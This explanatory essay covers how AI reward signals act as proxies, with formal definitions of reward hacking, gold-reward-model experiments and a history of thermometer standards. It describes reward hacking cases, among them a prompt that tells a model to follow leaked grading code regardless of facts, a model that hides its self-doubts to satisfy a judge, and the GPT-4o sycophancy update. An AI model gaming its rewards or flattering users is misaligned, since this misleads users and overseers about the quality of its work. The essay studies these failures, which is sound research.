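# Which reward signal counts as ground truth when every signal is a proxy

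## Reward signals and what they stand in for

A reward signal is a score or label that developers use to train or grade an artificial intelligence system. It can come from a chatbot user clicking a thumbs-up, a paid annotator choosing the better of two answers, or a program checking whether a piece of code runs. Computers can store and add up these signals, but no signal directly records the target, which is what people want from the system. Developers use signals as proxies for the target because they expect the two to correlate.

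Sooner or later two reward signals conflict, and someone has to decide which one to believe. That one becomes the privileged signal, the standard for judging whether the others are accurate. Engineers often call it the ground truth, but it is also a proxy, and nobody can check it directly against the target. Early thermometer makers had much the same problem, because their instruments disagreed and they had no independent way to measure temperature. Most of the tools for thinking about this problem come from the philosophy and practice of measurement.

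### How a number trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and changes so as to receive higher rewards in future. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing the expected sum of these rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is true. They prove that a reward function, with a suitable discount on later rewards, can express preferences between possible histories exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires that any two options can be compared, and another rules out circular preferences. They first prove this for an agent that has its own goals, then extend it to an agent that only receives the reward while its designer holds the goal. Commercial language models,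 the programs behind chatbots, are of the second kind, because developers and users hold the goal and the reward has to come from another source.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop. The developer gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them with a weighted mix of reward signals, and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on where the ratings come from.

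In an invented example, a small web shop's nightly invoice export crashes whenever a customer has left the postcode blank. The owner asks an AI coding assistant for help, and it offers two fixes. Fix A catches the error and skips that invoice, so the export runs to the end. Fix B, which changes three files, rewrites the code that reads addresses so that a blank postcode no longer causes an error and every invoice goes out.

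One way to rate the fixes is to ask people. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models, lists the usual formats: a choice between two answers, a graded scale, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a pick from many. Nearly everyone trains on pairs, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", partly because people can tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write it themselves. But training needs millions of ratings, and people are too slow to provide them all, so developers train a reward model, a second network that learns from the pairs to give any response a numerical score.

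The standard recipe, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, is a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. If the reward model gives Fix A the score a and Fix B the score b, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

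If answer A scores 1.8 and answer B scores 0.6, then b − a is −1.2, e^(−1.2) is about 0.30, and the probability that the person chooses A is 1/1.30, or about 77%. Equal scores would give 50%. During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, which is about 0.26 if the person chose A and about 1.46 if the person chose B. Over many thousands of pairs, training raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both would leave it at 77%, so a score of 1.8 has no meaning by itself.

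When a task has a checkable answer, a program that marks outputs right or wrong, called a verifier, can replace the reward model. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model writes several candidate solutions to a question, the verifier returns 1 for each solution it marks correct and 0 for the rest, and the update makes the solutions that scored 1 more likely. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones.

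Medical advice and legal drafting have no answer key of that kind. Developers there use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, and often give it a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria, with positive weights for virtues and negative weights for faults, and the judge marks each criterion as met or not met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such rubrics to extend the verifier method to tasks without a single right answer. For the invoice bug, a rubric might give 5 points if the crash no longer occurs, 3 if the explanation is clear, and −2 if the fix changes code that the user did not mention. Suppose the judge finds that both fixes earn the 8 points but B also has the fault. One common formula divides the total by the sum of the positive weights, which gives A a reward of 8/8 = 1 and B a reward of 6/8 = 0.75. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based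 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses another formula, which adds points for each fault avoided and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs, so B gets 8/10 = 0.80. B's reward therefore depends on the formula and weights people choose, even when the judge's findings are the same.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes human comparisons, AI grades and program checks as ways of compressing a rich, unobserved objective into one number. The survey defines the proxy gap as an output's true value minus its proxy score. This subtraction requires both quantities to be on the same scale, which a Bradley-Terry score doesn't provide because it has no natural zero. The survey's definition of a misspecified reward is easier to use because it depends only on order. A proxy is misspecified when it ranks outputs differently than the unobserved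 objective would.

Training makes such errors worse, for a reason known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure when people start aiming at it.

Lambert separates this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the model gets better at earning the score, even on new examples, but the score was never quite the right target. When the optimized signal goes up while the privileged signal goes down, researchers call this reward hacking. The usual precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because the score is trustworthy only near that point.

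### Six verdicts on two fixes

The table gives six signals for the invoice bug. All the entries are invented.

| Signal | Fix A (skips the invoice) | Fix B (repairs the address code) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 40 of 40 pass | 39 of 40 pass | A |
| User's click | thumbs-up | thumbs-down | A |
| Reward model | 1.8 | 0.6 | A |
| Expert reviewer | rejects | approves | B |
| Model judge with written principles | 1.00 | 0.75 | A |
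| Six months later | export runs, but 212 invoices never went out | still works | B |

Four of the six signals favor Fix A, but a majority vote would be a poor way to choose between the fixes. The reward model learned from clicks like this user's, so those two rows nearly count the same opinion twice. The test that Fix B fails expects the wording of an old error message, and no test checks whether an invoice with a blank postcode goes out. The expert read the code and saw that Fix A hides the problem.

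The last row is the closest to what the owner wanted, but its results arrive half a year too late to train on. In practice, the owner would also install only one of the fixes, so the other cell would be empty. And the row is still a proxy, because an unrelated software update in month four could have broken Fix B without making it a bad fix.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of rewards for coding assistants by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, explains why so many imperfect signals remain in use. The team wants a signal that is easy to run at scale, faithful to what the user intended, and hard to game, and finds that the common options each have two of these properties. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the user intended. Model judges are also easy to run at scale and can assess more of the user's intent,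 but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Expert review is faithful and hard to game, but there are not enough experts.

They regard users as the most faithful source, but users rarely give a verdict. In a dataset of more than half a million exchanges between the company's engineers and a coding assistant, excluding opening requests, 76.6% of user replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers mostly move on to the next request. Even these figures don't come directly from users, because a model judge classified the replies.

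### Training, measuring and defining success

A signal can train the system, measure the result, or define what counts as success. People often use the same number for all three, so it is easy to overlook that each use requires different qualities. A training signal has to be easy to obtain and has to distinguish better from worse among the responses the model currently produces. A measuring signal has to stay accurate on the finished system, including on whatever behavior training has pushed it toward. Defining success is a decision, so accuracy hardly applies. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that different performance metrics typically rank the same policies (rules for choosing actions) differently, so a perfect optimizer is only as good as the metric it is given.

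In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra describe the standard pipeline's reward model, trained model and evaluation metrics as numerically decoupled, meaning that nothing in the mathematics makes a gain in one produce a gain in the others. Lambert later called reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Reward models usually match held-out human choices 60 to 75% of the time, and higher accuracy does not necessarily produce a better chatbot.

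In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) distinguish a training verifier, which supplies the rewards, from a "golden" verifier, a leading language model that scores the results, and from an unattainable oracle that is always right. They trained small language models on medical, legal and financial tasks under a range of model judges, and found that the judge that agreed best with the golden verifiers often did not produce the best model. On one set of medical tasks, a model scored 0.37 when trained under GPT oss 20B and 0.46 when trained under Grok 4.20, although GPT oss 20B had agreed more closely with the golden verifiers.

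Agreement was still informative, since some very weak judges did real damage. But it counts every criterion equally, whereas training depends on weighted totals and on how responses to the same prompt compare with one another. The jobs also differ in cost. Grading a thousand medical tasks cost about $133 with the golden verifier Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with Gemma 4 26B. The model trained on Gemma's grades scored 0.45. The golden verifiers awarded all these scores, so the experiment shows which judge trains best by their standard. Plesner and colleagues are clear that agreement with that standard does not establish correctness.

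Confusing what different signals are for can do harm outside the laboratory. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them into impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before release, automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users gave good results, but some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial and launched the update, which it has since described as "the wrong call". It began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

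The trial's metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that had helped train the model. If users' clicks favored flattery, that bias would affect both the training and the trial. In explaining what its evaluations had missed, OpenAI pointed to its Model Spec, a written statement of intended behavior that discourages sycophancy. The Model Spec defined success, but no pre-launch evaluation had tested whether the model followed it on sycophancy.

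### Two meanings of "ground truth"

The phrase "ground truth" is ambiguous, which hides much of this. Specialists in remote sensing have used it since the 1960s for measurements taken at ground level, as opposed to readings of an image from far away, so in their sense it refers to a fact about the world. Machine learning borrowed the phrase for the labels in a dataset. In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) define it in successive sentences as information known to be true on objective evidence and as the data that teaches an algorithm. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes the second meaning more bluntly as "whatever labelers label".

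In a widely used mushroom dataset, the label "poisonous" does not always mean that a species is known to be poisonous. The compilers took their labels from a field guide and classed species of unknown edibility as poisonous. The dataset no longer records which species those were. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) uses this and other cases to argue that reference data always reflect choices that could have been different. In another of its examples, researchers sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and got a classifier to 74% accuracy. When they merged the types into five, accuracy rose to 92%. The right set of labels depends on what a mission planner needs to know.

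That case is convincing about datasets, but it doesn't show that there are no facts behind the labels. A mushroom is either poisonous or not, whatever its label, and a good label helps someone find out which. With AI assistants the fact is harder to pin down, because what a user wants may be vague or may change. Some facts still don't depend on the labeling scheme, such as the fact that 212 invoices are missing.

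Treating labels as fact because they serve as ground truth can mislead people about how well a tool will work. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital while its managers assessed five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them. The labels recorded the experts' conclusions but not the practices experts use to handle their own uncertainty.

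In work on coding assistants, the signal treated as ground truth varies, even within a single paper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classes unit tests as "ground-truth verification", but acknowledges that a model may exploit weak ones. The Qwen Team remove training tasks whose tests do not match the instructions, then later in the same paper use each project's original tests as "approximate ground truth" for checking a model judge. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that code can pass its tests and still be wrong, and trains instead with a verifier that checks a formal specification for all inputs. It still uses withheld tests to measure its headline gain on repository repairs, from 59.6% to 72.5% of issues resolved. Some experimenters simply declare one reward model "gold" and test another against it.

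None of this is inconsistent, because an experiment has to treat some signal as final, and the researchers said which one they chose. But being ground truth is a role they gave that signal, not a fact about it, so the choice needs a reason. What could justify giving one signal authority over the rest if nobody can check it against the target? When should evidence from signals with less authority be enough to correct or replace it, as the expert's rejection of Fix A perhaps should have been? How could a disinterested outsider audit the choice?

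## "True reward" in definitions and experiments

Researchers have to study reward hacking before those questions are settled. To show that a system raised a proxy at the expense of something else, they need a measure of that other thing, and they usually call that measure the "true reward". In most of this research, they stipulate the true reward by picking a formula, an answer key or a model and treating its output as the truth for the length of the study.

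### Hackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average under signal 1, and J₂(π) for the same under signal 2. The two signals are hackable if, among the policies under consideration, there is some pair π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

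Switching from π to π′ raises one score and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the signals are unhackable, and a developer can raise either one without lowering the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is truly worth 1 point, but the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. The robot may neglect the kitchen, yet this proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the owner rewards only the attic, the pair becomes hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward.

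Even the safe version stops being safe once the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and decides by coin toss whether to clean the attic averages a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 1.5, so the two signals rank the robots in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. Their theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose at random. If two signals are unhackable in this setting, and neither gives every policy the same score, then they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract is looser and implies that one of the signals must be constant. The theorem also allows equivalent signals, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*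 (2026) restates it in that form.

The proof is easiest to follow for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose two signals are unhackable. Take a policy that is best under both and a policy that is worst under both, and use a weighted coin to choose between them. Changing the weight gives a continuous range of mixtures from worst to best. Any other policy π ties with some mixture on signal 1 and with some mixture on signal 2. If those mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than π on one signal and lower on the other, which contradicts the assumption. So π ties with the same mixture on both signals. Since this holds for every π, both signals rank the policies the same way.

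The result still holds if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that hardly ever act at random. It doesn't hold for a finite set of policies. For such a set, Skalse and colleagues show that every signal has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy is expected to take each action in each state) must not all lie on one line, a condition missing from the original theorem. Rewards are linear in those counts, so a signal either ties all the policies on a line or ranks them in one of two opposite orders.

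The definition doesn't identify one of the signals as true. The invoice bug is an example with two policies and two signals. One assistant always writes fixes like Fix A, which skips the faulty invoice, and another always writes fixes like Fix B, which repairs the address code.

| Policy | Signal 1: share of tests passed | Signal 2: expert approval |
|---|---|---|
| Always skip | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always repair | 0.975 | 1 |

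The pair is hackable because skipping scores higher on tests and repairing scores higher on approval. If the owner calls expert approval the true reward, training that moves the assistant from repairing to skipping is reward hacking, since the assistant has learned to pass tests with bad code. If the owner instead calls the tests the true reward and trains on approval, training that moves the assistant from skipping to repairing is reward hacking, since the assistant has learned to please an expert with code that breaks a test. The numbers in the table and the inequality are the same in both cases, and the second seems absurd only to someone who already knows that 212 invoices went missing.

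Skalse and colleagues noticed the symmetry and called it "counter-intuitive", since they had set out to distinguish a proxy from the truth. They considered counting only changes that raise the proxy, but this gives the same definition. They also defined a one-way relation, called simplification, in which one signal may treat as equal some policies that the other distinguishes, but must otherwise rank policies the same way. This relation distinguishes the two signals only by which is coarser, and the coarser signal can easily be the more trustworthy one, as when a pass-or-fail verdict is reliable and the percentage behind it is mostly noise.

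They concede that the definition is "arguably too strict", because it counts behavior that no training run would ever find. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if its reward undervalues doing so. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) nevertheless calls the definition canonical, and states it for a pair of rewards without marking either as true.

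The theorem therefore can't show by itself that a proxy is unsafe. By the same reasoning, if two conscientious experts' rankings of policies differ anywhere, their scores are hackable with respect to each other. To conclude that a proxy is unsafe, one also needs a reason from outside the mathematics why the other signal should take precedence.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that engineers choose a proxy by picturing ordinary behavior and picking a number that correlates with what they want under that behavior. To match this practice, their definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A signal is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward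 than the base policy.

One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, the two rise and fall together. When they trained the cars on average speed alone, the cars learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the base policy to about −57,000.

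Correlation is symmetric, but this definition of hacking isn't, because it depends on what happens to one signal when somebody optimizes the other. Swapping the labels in the traffic case would require a different experiment, which could have a different result. The cars would have to be trained on commute time to see whether average speed fell below its starting level.

But the direction depends on which signal the developer optimized in training, not on which signal is closer to what people want. A developer who trained on commute time and watched average speed could apply the same two definitions with "true" attached to speed. In another test case, a simulated pandemic, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions, which the true reward includes. Many people would say that a public health policy ought to leave out political cost,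 and for them the two labels should be swapped.

The paper's main theorem has a similar dependence. It gives a guaranteed minimum for the gain in true reward:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D)).

Here r is the correlation under the base policy, D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behavior has moved from the base policy's, and each gain is in standard deviations of its own signal. Suppose the proxy has risen by 1 and D is 2. If r is 0.8, the true reward has risen by at least 0.19. If r is 0.4, the bound is −0.74, which doesn't guarantee any improvement. A developer therefore needs to know r to use the guarantee, and calculating r requires readings of the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues could calculate it because they had stipulated the true reward.

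They also tested the method on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. In the other environments, they trained one policy directly on the true reward to see how well a policy could do. They skipped this step for the language model because they found that the large reward model "could be hacked" too, given enough optimization. Calling that hacking requires a further standard, which their definitions would then have to treat as the true reward.

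### The gold reward model

The practice of treating one reward model as the truth and testing another against it goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before the results get worse by human standards. Measuring that with people would have taken a very large number of paid comparisons. In place of human judges, they used a reward model that OpenAI had earlier trained on human choices, which they called the gold reward model. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

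The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and held back the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy selects the one with the highest score, so that a larger n means stronger optimization. To measure how far the model had moved from its starting point they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root, d. The gold score R then followed two simple curves:

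best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The gold score starts at 0 by definition. The coefficient α describes how quickly it rises at first, and β describes how strongly it curves back down. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to 0 when d is 5. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at about 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and returns to 0 when d is about 7.4.

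In the experiments, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β in best-of-n sampling, so the decline was gentler. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting point produced no measurable gain. It had about the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

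They think most of the decline comes from responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it long after extra length stops helping.

All of this concerns the gap between the proxy and the gold model. Gao and colleagues name a second gap, between the labels that serve as ground truth and "the actual human intent", and say the main limitation of their work is that their set-up doesn't include it. Human labelers sometimes choose an option that only appears to be what they wanted. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on judgments like that would give the fake grasp a perfect score, and the error wouldn't show up in any of the paper's curves.

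Later researchers have kept the design and sometimes added another layer of proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Because these methods give no proxy scores to plot, the paper uses how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer as "a proxy for gold reward", which is itself a proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a gold model of 70 billion parameters to label data for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They call this a "real-world annotation setup", although the gold model is the annotator. Their new formula accounts for 97 to 99% of the variation in their results.

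### A true reward assembled from judges

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) studies a way to improve a language model by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each request, instead of changing the network. One model proposes new instructions, another follows them, and the instructions that earn more reward are kept. If the reward has a loophole, the instructions that are kept tend to describe it in plain English, so a person can read the description and delete it.

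To show that deleting it helps, they need a true reward as well as a proxy. They define the true reward as a hypothetical reward function "that we would be happy to optimize", and they build one for each of three environments.

The first environment uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. Half the questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as what looks like a fragment of the grading code. The proxy rewards the hinted answer when there is a hint and the correct answer otherwise. The true reward always goes to the correct answer, so it can be computed from the answer key without a judge.

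In the second, a simulated user asks about a delusional idea, for instance whether the new streetlights are watching them. Notes on past conversations show whether this user trusts AI blindly or checks what it tells them. GPT-5-mini grades the reply. For trusting users, the proxy is how much the reply agrees with the delusion. The true reward is calculated the same way for every user, as the average of five grades: whether the reply offers a more realistic explanation, suggests talking to a human, mentions the lack of evidence, shows empathy, and teaches relevant facts. Replies that agree with the delusion lose part of that score.

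The third is a word game. The model has to link two words through a chain of common phrases, as "fast food" links FAST to FOOD, and then list every reason its own links might be invalid. For the proxy, GPT-5-mini reads the whole response and decides whether each link is valid. An honest list of doubts can lead it to reject a link, so the model scores higher by leaving its doubts out. The true reward is the average of two scores. GPT-5-mini judges the chain again with the commentary removed, and a stronger judge, GPT-5, checks whether the response contained any real self-criticism. The proxy and half of the true reward come from the same judge with the same instructions, and differ only in how much of the response the judge sees.

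The winning prompts scored much higher on the proxy than on the true reward. One prompt for the hinted questions told the model to follow any grading code it found, regardless of the facts, and scored 0.90 on the proxy but 0.38 on the true reward. The best prompt for the delusional users scored 0.83 on the proxy and 0.46 on the true reward, and the best for the word game scored 0.63 and 0.24. In the word game, deleting the offending instructions raised the average true reward from 0.39 to 0.49.

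Two people checked some of the judges by labeling 120 items each. The judges agreed with them on 88% of labels, and the two people agreed with each other on 93%. But most of the items tested only whether a judge could tell that a prompt, or a model's written reasoning, stated the hack openly. On whether a response actually hacked, the judges matched the human labels in 48 of 60 comparisons, or 80%. The check covered the test for self-criticism that makes up half of the word game's true reward, but not the five grades for replies to delusional users or the verdicts on word links. The annotators also worked from the same rubrics as the judges, so the agreement shows that the judges applied the rubrics much as a person would, not that the rubrics describe good behavior.

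Biddulph and Carroll acknowledge that the five criteria are a stand-in for their real preferences, and that a model which always sent users to talk to a human and was always as empathetic as possible "would be undesirable". The true reward in this environment therefore doesn't meet their own definition, since they would not be happy to optimize it. It still serves their purpose, because they needed a number that falls when the model flatters a deluded user and recovers when the model stops.

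### Divergence and distance

These cases support a general argument about what such experiments can measure. It has four premises.

1. The researchers compute the true reward from a formula, an answer key or a model that they chose.
2. They optimize a different signal and record what happens to the chosen one.
3. At no point do they compare the chosen signal with the target, because nobody has a direct reading of the target.
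4. Two signals can drift apart in the same way whether the target is close to one of them or far from both.

If all four hold, the experiments measure how far two signals diverge, not how far either is from the target. Suppose a gold score rises to 1.25 and then falls back to 0. If the gold model scores confident answers too highly, as the proxy does, users may have become worse off well before the peak. If it gives low scores to an unfamiliar style that users would have enjoyed, they may have been better off long after the peak.

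The first two premises only describe the method, and researchers are open about both. The third is weakest for the hinted questions. One of them asks who the father of Zeus was, and the answer in Greek mythology is Cronus, regardless of what anyone stipulates. People who ask that question want that answer, so the answer key nearly matches what they want, and the fall to 0.38 means that the model got worse at providing it. Gold models are an intermediate case. The 6-billion-parameter model learned from human choices, so its scores are some evidence of what people like, at least for responses similar to those it was trained on.

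This doesn't refute the argument, but it shows where the missing information comes from. People trust the answer key because they know about mythology, and they distrust the five criteria because they can imagine a bad reply that satisfies all of them. Neither judgment comes from the experiment. The same pair of curves would be strong evidence of harm in one case and weak evidence in another, depending on what was already known about the signal treated as the true reward.

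Stipulating the true reward is well justified because controlled study would be nearly impossible without it. Statisticians routinely test methods on simulated data because only then can they know the right answer. A gold model gives the same advantage. It can score 60,000 responses to a prompt consistently, and it lets researchers vary the size of the proxy a thousandfold while everything else stays fixed. They can also attribute the entire measured gap to the proxy, since the labels contain no errors by construction. With human labelers, they couldn't tell how much of a decline came from the proxy and how much from the labelers.

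The defense works for conditional claims. If people wanted what the gold model rewards, optimizing a proxy trained on 90,000 of its verdicts would help up to a point and then do harm, so perfectly consistent labels do not prevent the problem. Applying the size of the effect to real users requires assuming that human wishes differ from a reward model in roughly the way one reward model differs from another. Gao and colleagues doubt this, because reward models may have a good deal in common. In their experiment the gold and proxy models had the same architecture. The measured gap is not necessarily a minimum either, because the mismatch between labels and intent could partly cancel it.

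### Whether a reward has to be true

A more radical response is that the search for a true reward rests on a misunderstanding of what rewards do. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues this in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, using the example of an agent that receives reward for picking up trash. Turner thinks the reward is usually better understood as a cause that strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognizing trash and moving toward it, than as a statement of how good it is to have the trash put away. Turner concludes that trained agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, and that reward does not express the relative goodness of outcomes. If the second conclusion is right, it makes no sense to ask whether a reward is true, only whether it trains the agent in the intended way.

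Some of the best evidence for this view comes from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shows that an accurate reward model can be a poor one to train on. Accuracy here means the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the ground truth. It depends only on order, but training also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a reward model always ranks the invoice fixes correctly but gives the better one 0.501 and the worse one 0.500, it is perfectly accurate, but the language model has almost nothing to learn from.

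Razin and colleagues make this precise with reward variance, the spread of the scores that a reward model gives to the responses a language model is likely to write. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time becomes ten times as long.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, as the ground truth, and squeezed its scores together without changing their order to make a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. A language model trained on the squeezed scores improved much more slowly than models trained on ordinary reward models, which correctly ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of these flawed reward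 models even worked better than the ground truth itself. The advantage disappears with longer training, because the ground-truth score levels off sooner under the flawed model and may start to fall.

So a signal does not have to be true to be useful for training, as Plesner and colleagues' cheap judges also suggest. But "worked better" in these results means that the ArmoRM score went up faster. Without that score, Razin and colleagues could not have told which rewards worked better for training. They found much the same when they repeated the experiment with a different reward model as the ground truth, so the result doesn't depend on ArmoRM in particular, but it does require some signal to serve as the ground truth.

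If reward is only a cause that shapes the agent, as in Turner's chisel metaphor, the training signal doesn't have to be true, but the signal used to check whether training worked still does. Suppose an agent was trained with a reward for picking up trash, and the room now looks clean. The agent may have learned to put trash in the bin or to push it under the sofa. To find out, somebody has to look under the sofa and record what is there, and that record is another signal that can be wrong.

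## How thermometers got a standard

Natural philosophers had to choose a standard for temperature before there were accepted values to check it against. In the eighteenth century the usual thermometer was a liquid in a glass tube. The maker marked the liquid's level in melting ice as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, then divided the distance between them into equal steps. Thermometers made this way with different liquids matched at the two marks but gave different readings in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, reproduces these readings from the book. Each row shows three thermometers in the same bath.

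| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even the two marks were hard to establish. In 1776 the Royal Society in London appointed a committee on thermometers, because the best ones differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in where they marked the boiling point of water. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) recounts that the reading depended on the air pressure and seemed to depend on how violently the water boiled. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. That water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Hanging the thermometer in the steam at a fixed pressure, instead of dipping it in the water, gave a much steadier mark. Scientists still had to decide how to measure temperatures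 between the marks.

### A law nobody could test

Trusting a mercury thermometer means assuming that mercury expands by the same amount for every equal step in temperature. Testing this by heating mercury in equal steps would require a thermometer that is already accurate, to confirm that the steps are equal. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law, and sets it out in four steps.

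1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of liquid.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y, written X = f(Y).
4. We can't discover or test the form of f by experiment, because that would require values of X as well as values of Y.

The fourth step still allows people to know something about X. A hand can tell ice water from a warm bath, so f has to put those two in the right order. Even this weak requirement counts against using water in a thermometer, because water shrinks as it warms from 0°C to about 4°C before expanding, so two different baths can give the same reading. But a hand can't tell whether a bath is exactly halfway between freezing and boiling, where mercury and alcohol thermometers differ by 6 degrees.

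The invoice bug poses the same problem. X is how well a fix serves the shop owner, Y is the share of tests it passes, and f is the assumption that better fixes pass more tests. The owner can rank extreme cases without tests, since a fix that deletes the customer database is obviously worse than Fix A or Fix B. But to check f on Fix A and Fix B, we would need to know how good they are without relying on the tests.

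### Four answers

One answer is that the thermometers' readings don't really conflict. The physicist Percy Bridgman came to this view, known as operationalism, after creating pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Every known gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones with no established gauge to check them against. In 1927 he concluded that each way of measuring defines a separate concept, which strictly ought to have its own name (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009). Mercury-temperature and alcohol-temperature are then two quantities, and each thermometer measures its own correctly. Bridgman allowed scientists to use one name for both only where the two methods give the same numbers. On this view, Fix A in the invoice example has more test-quality and Fix B has more expert-quality, and these results don't conflict.

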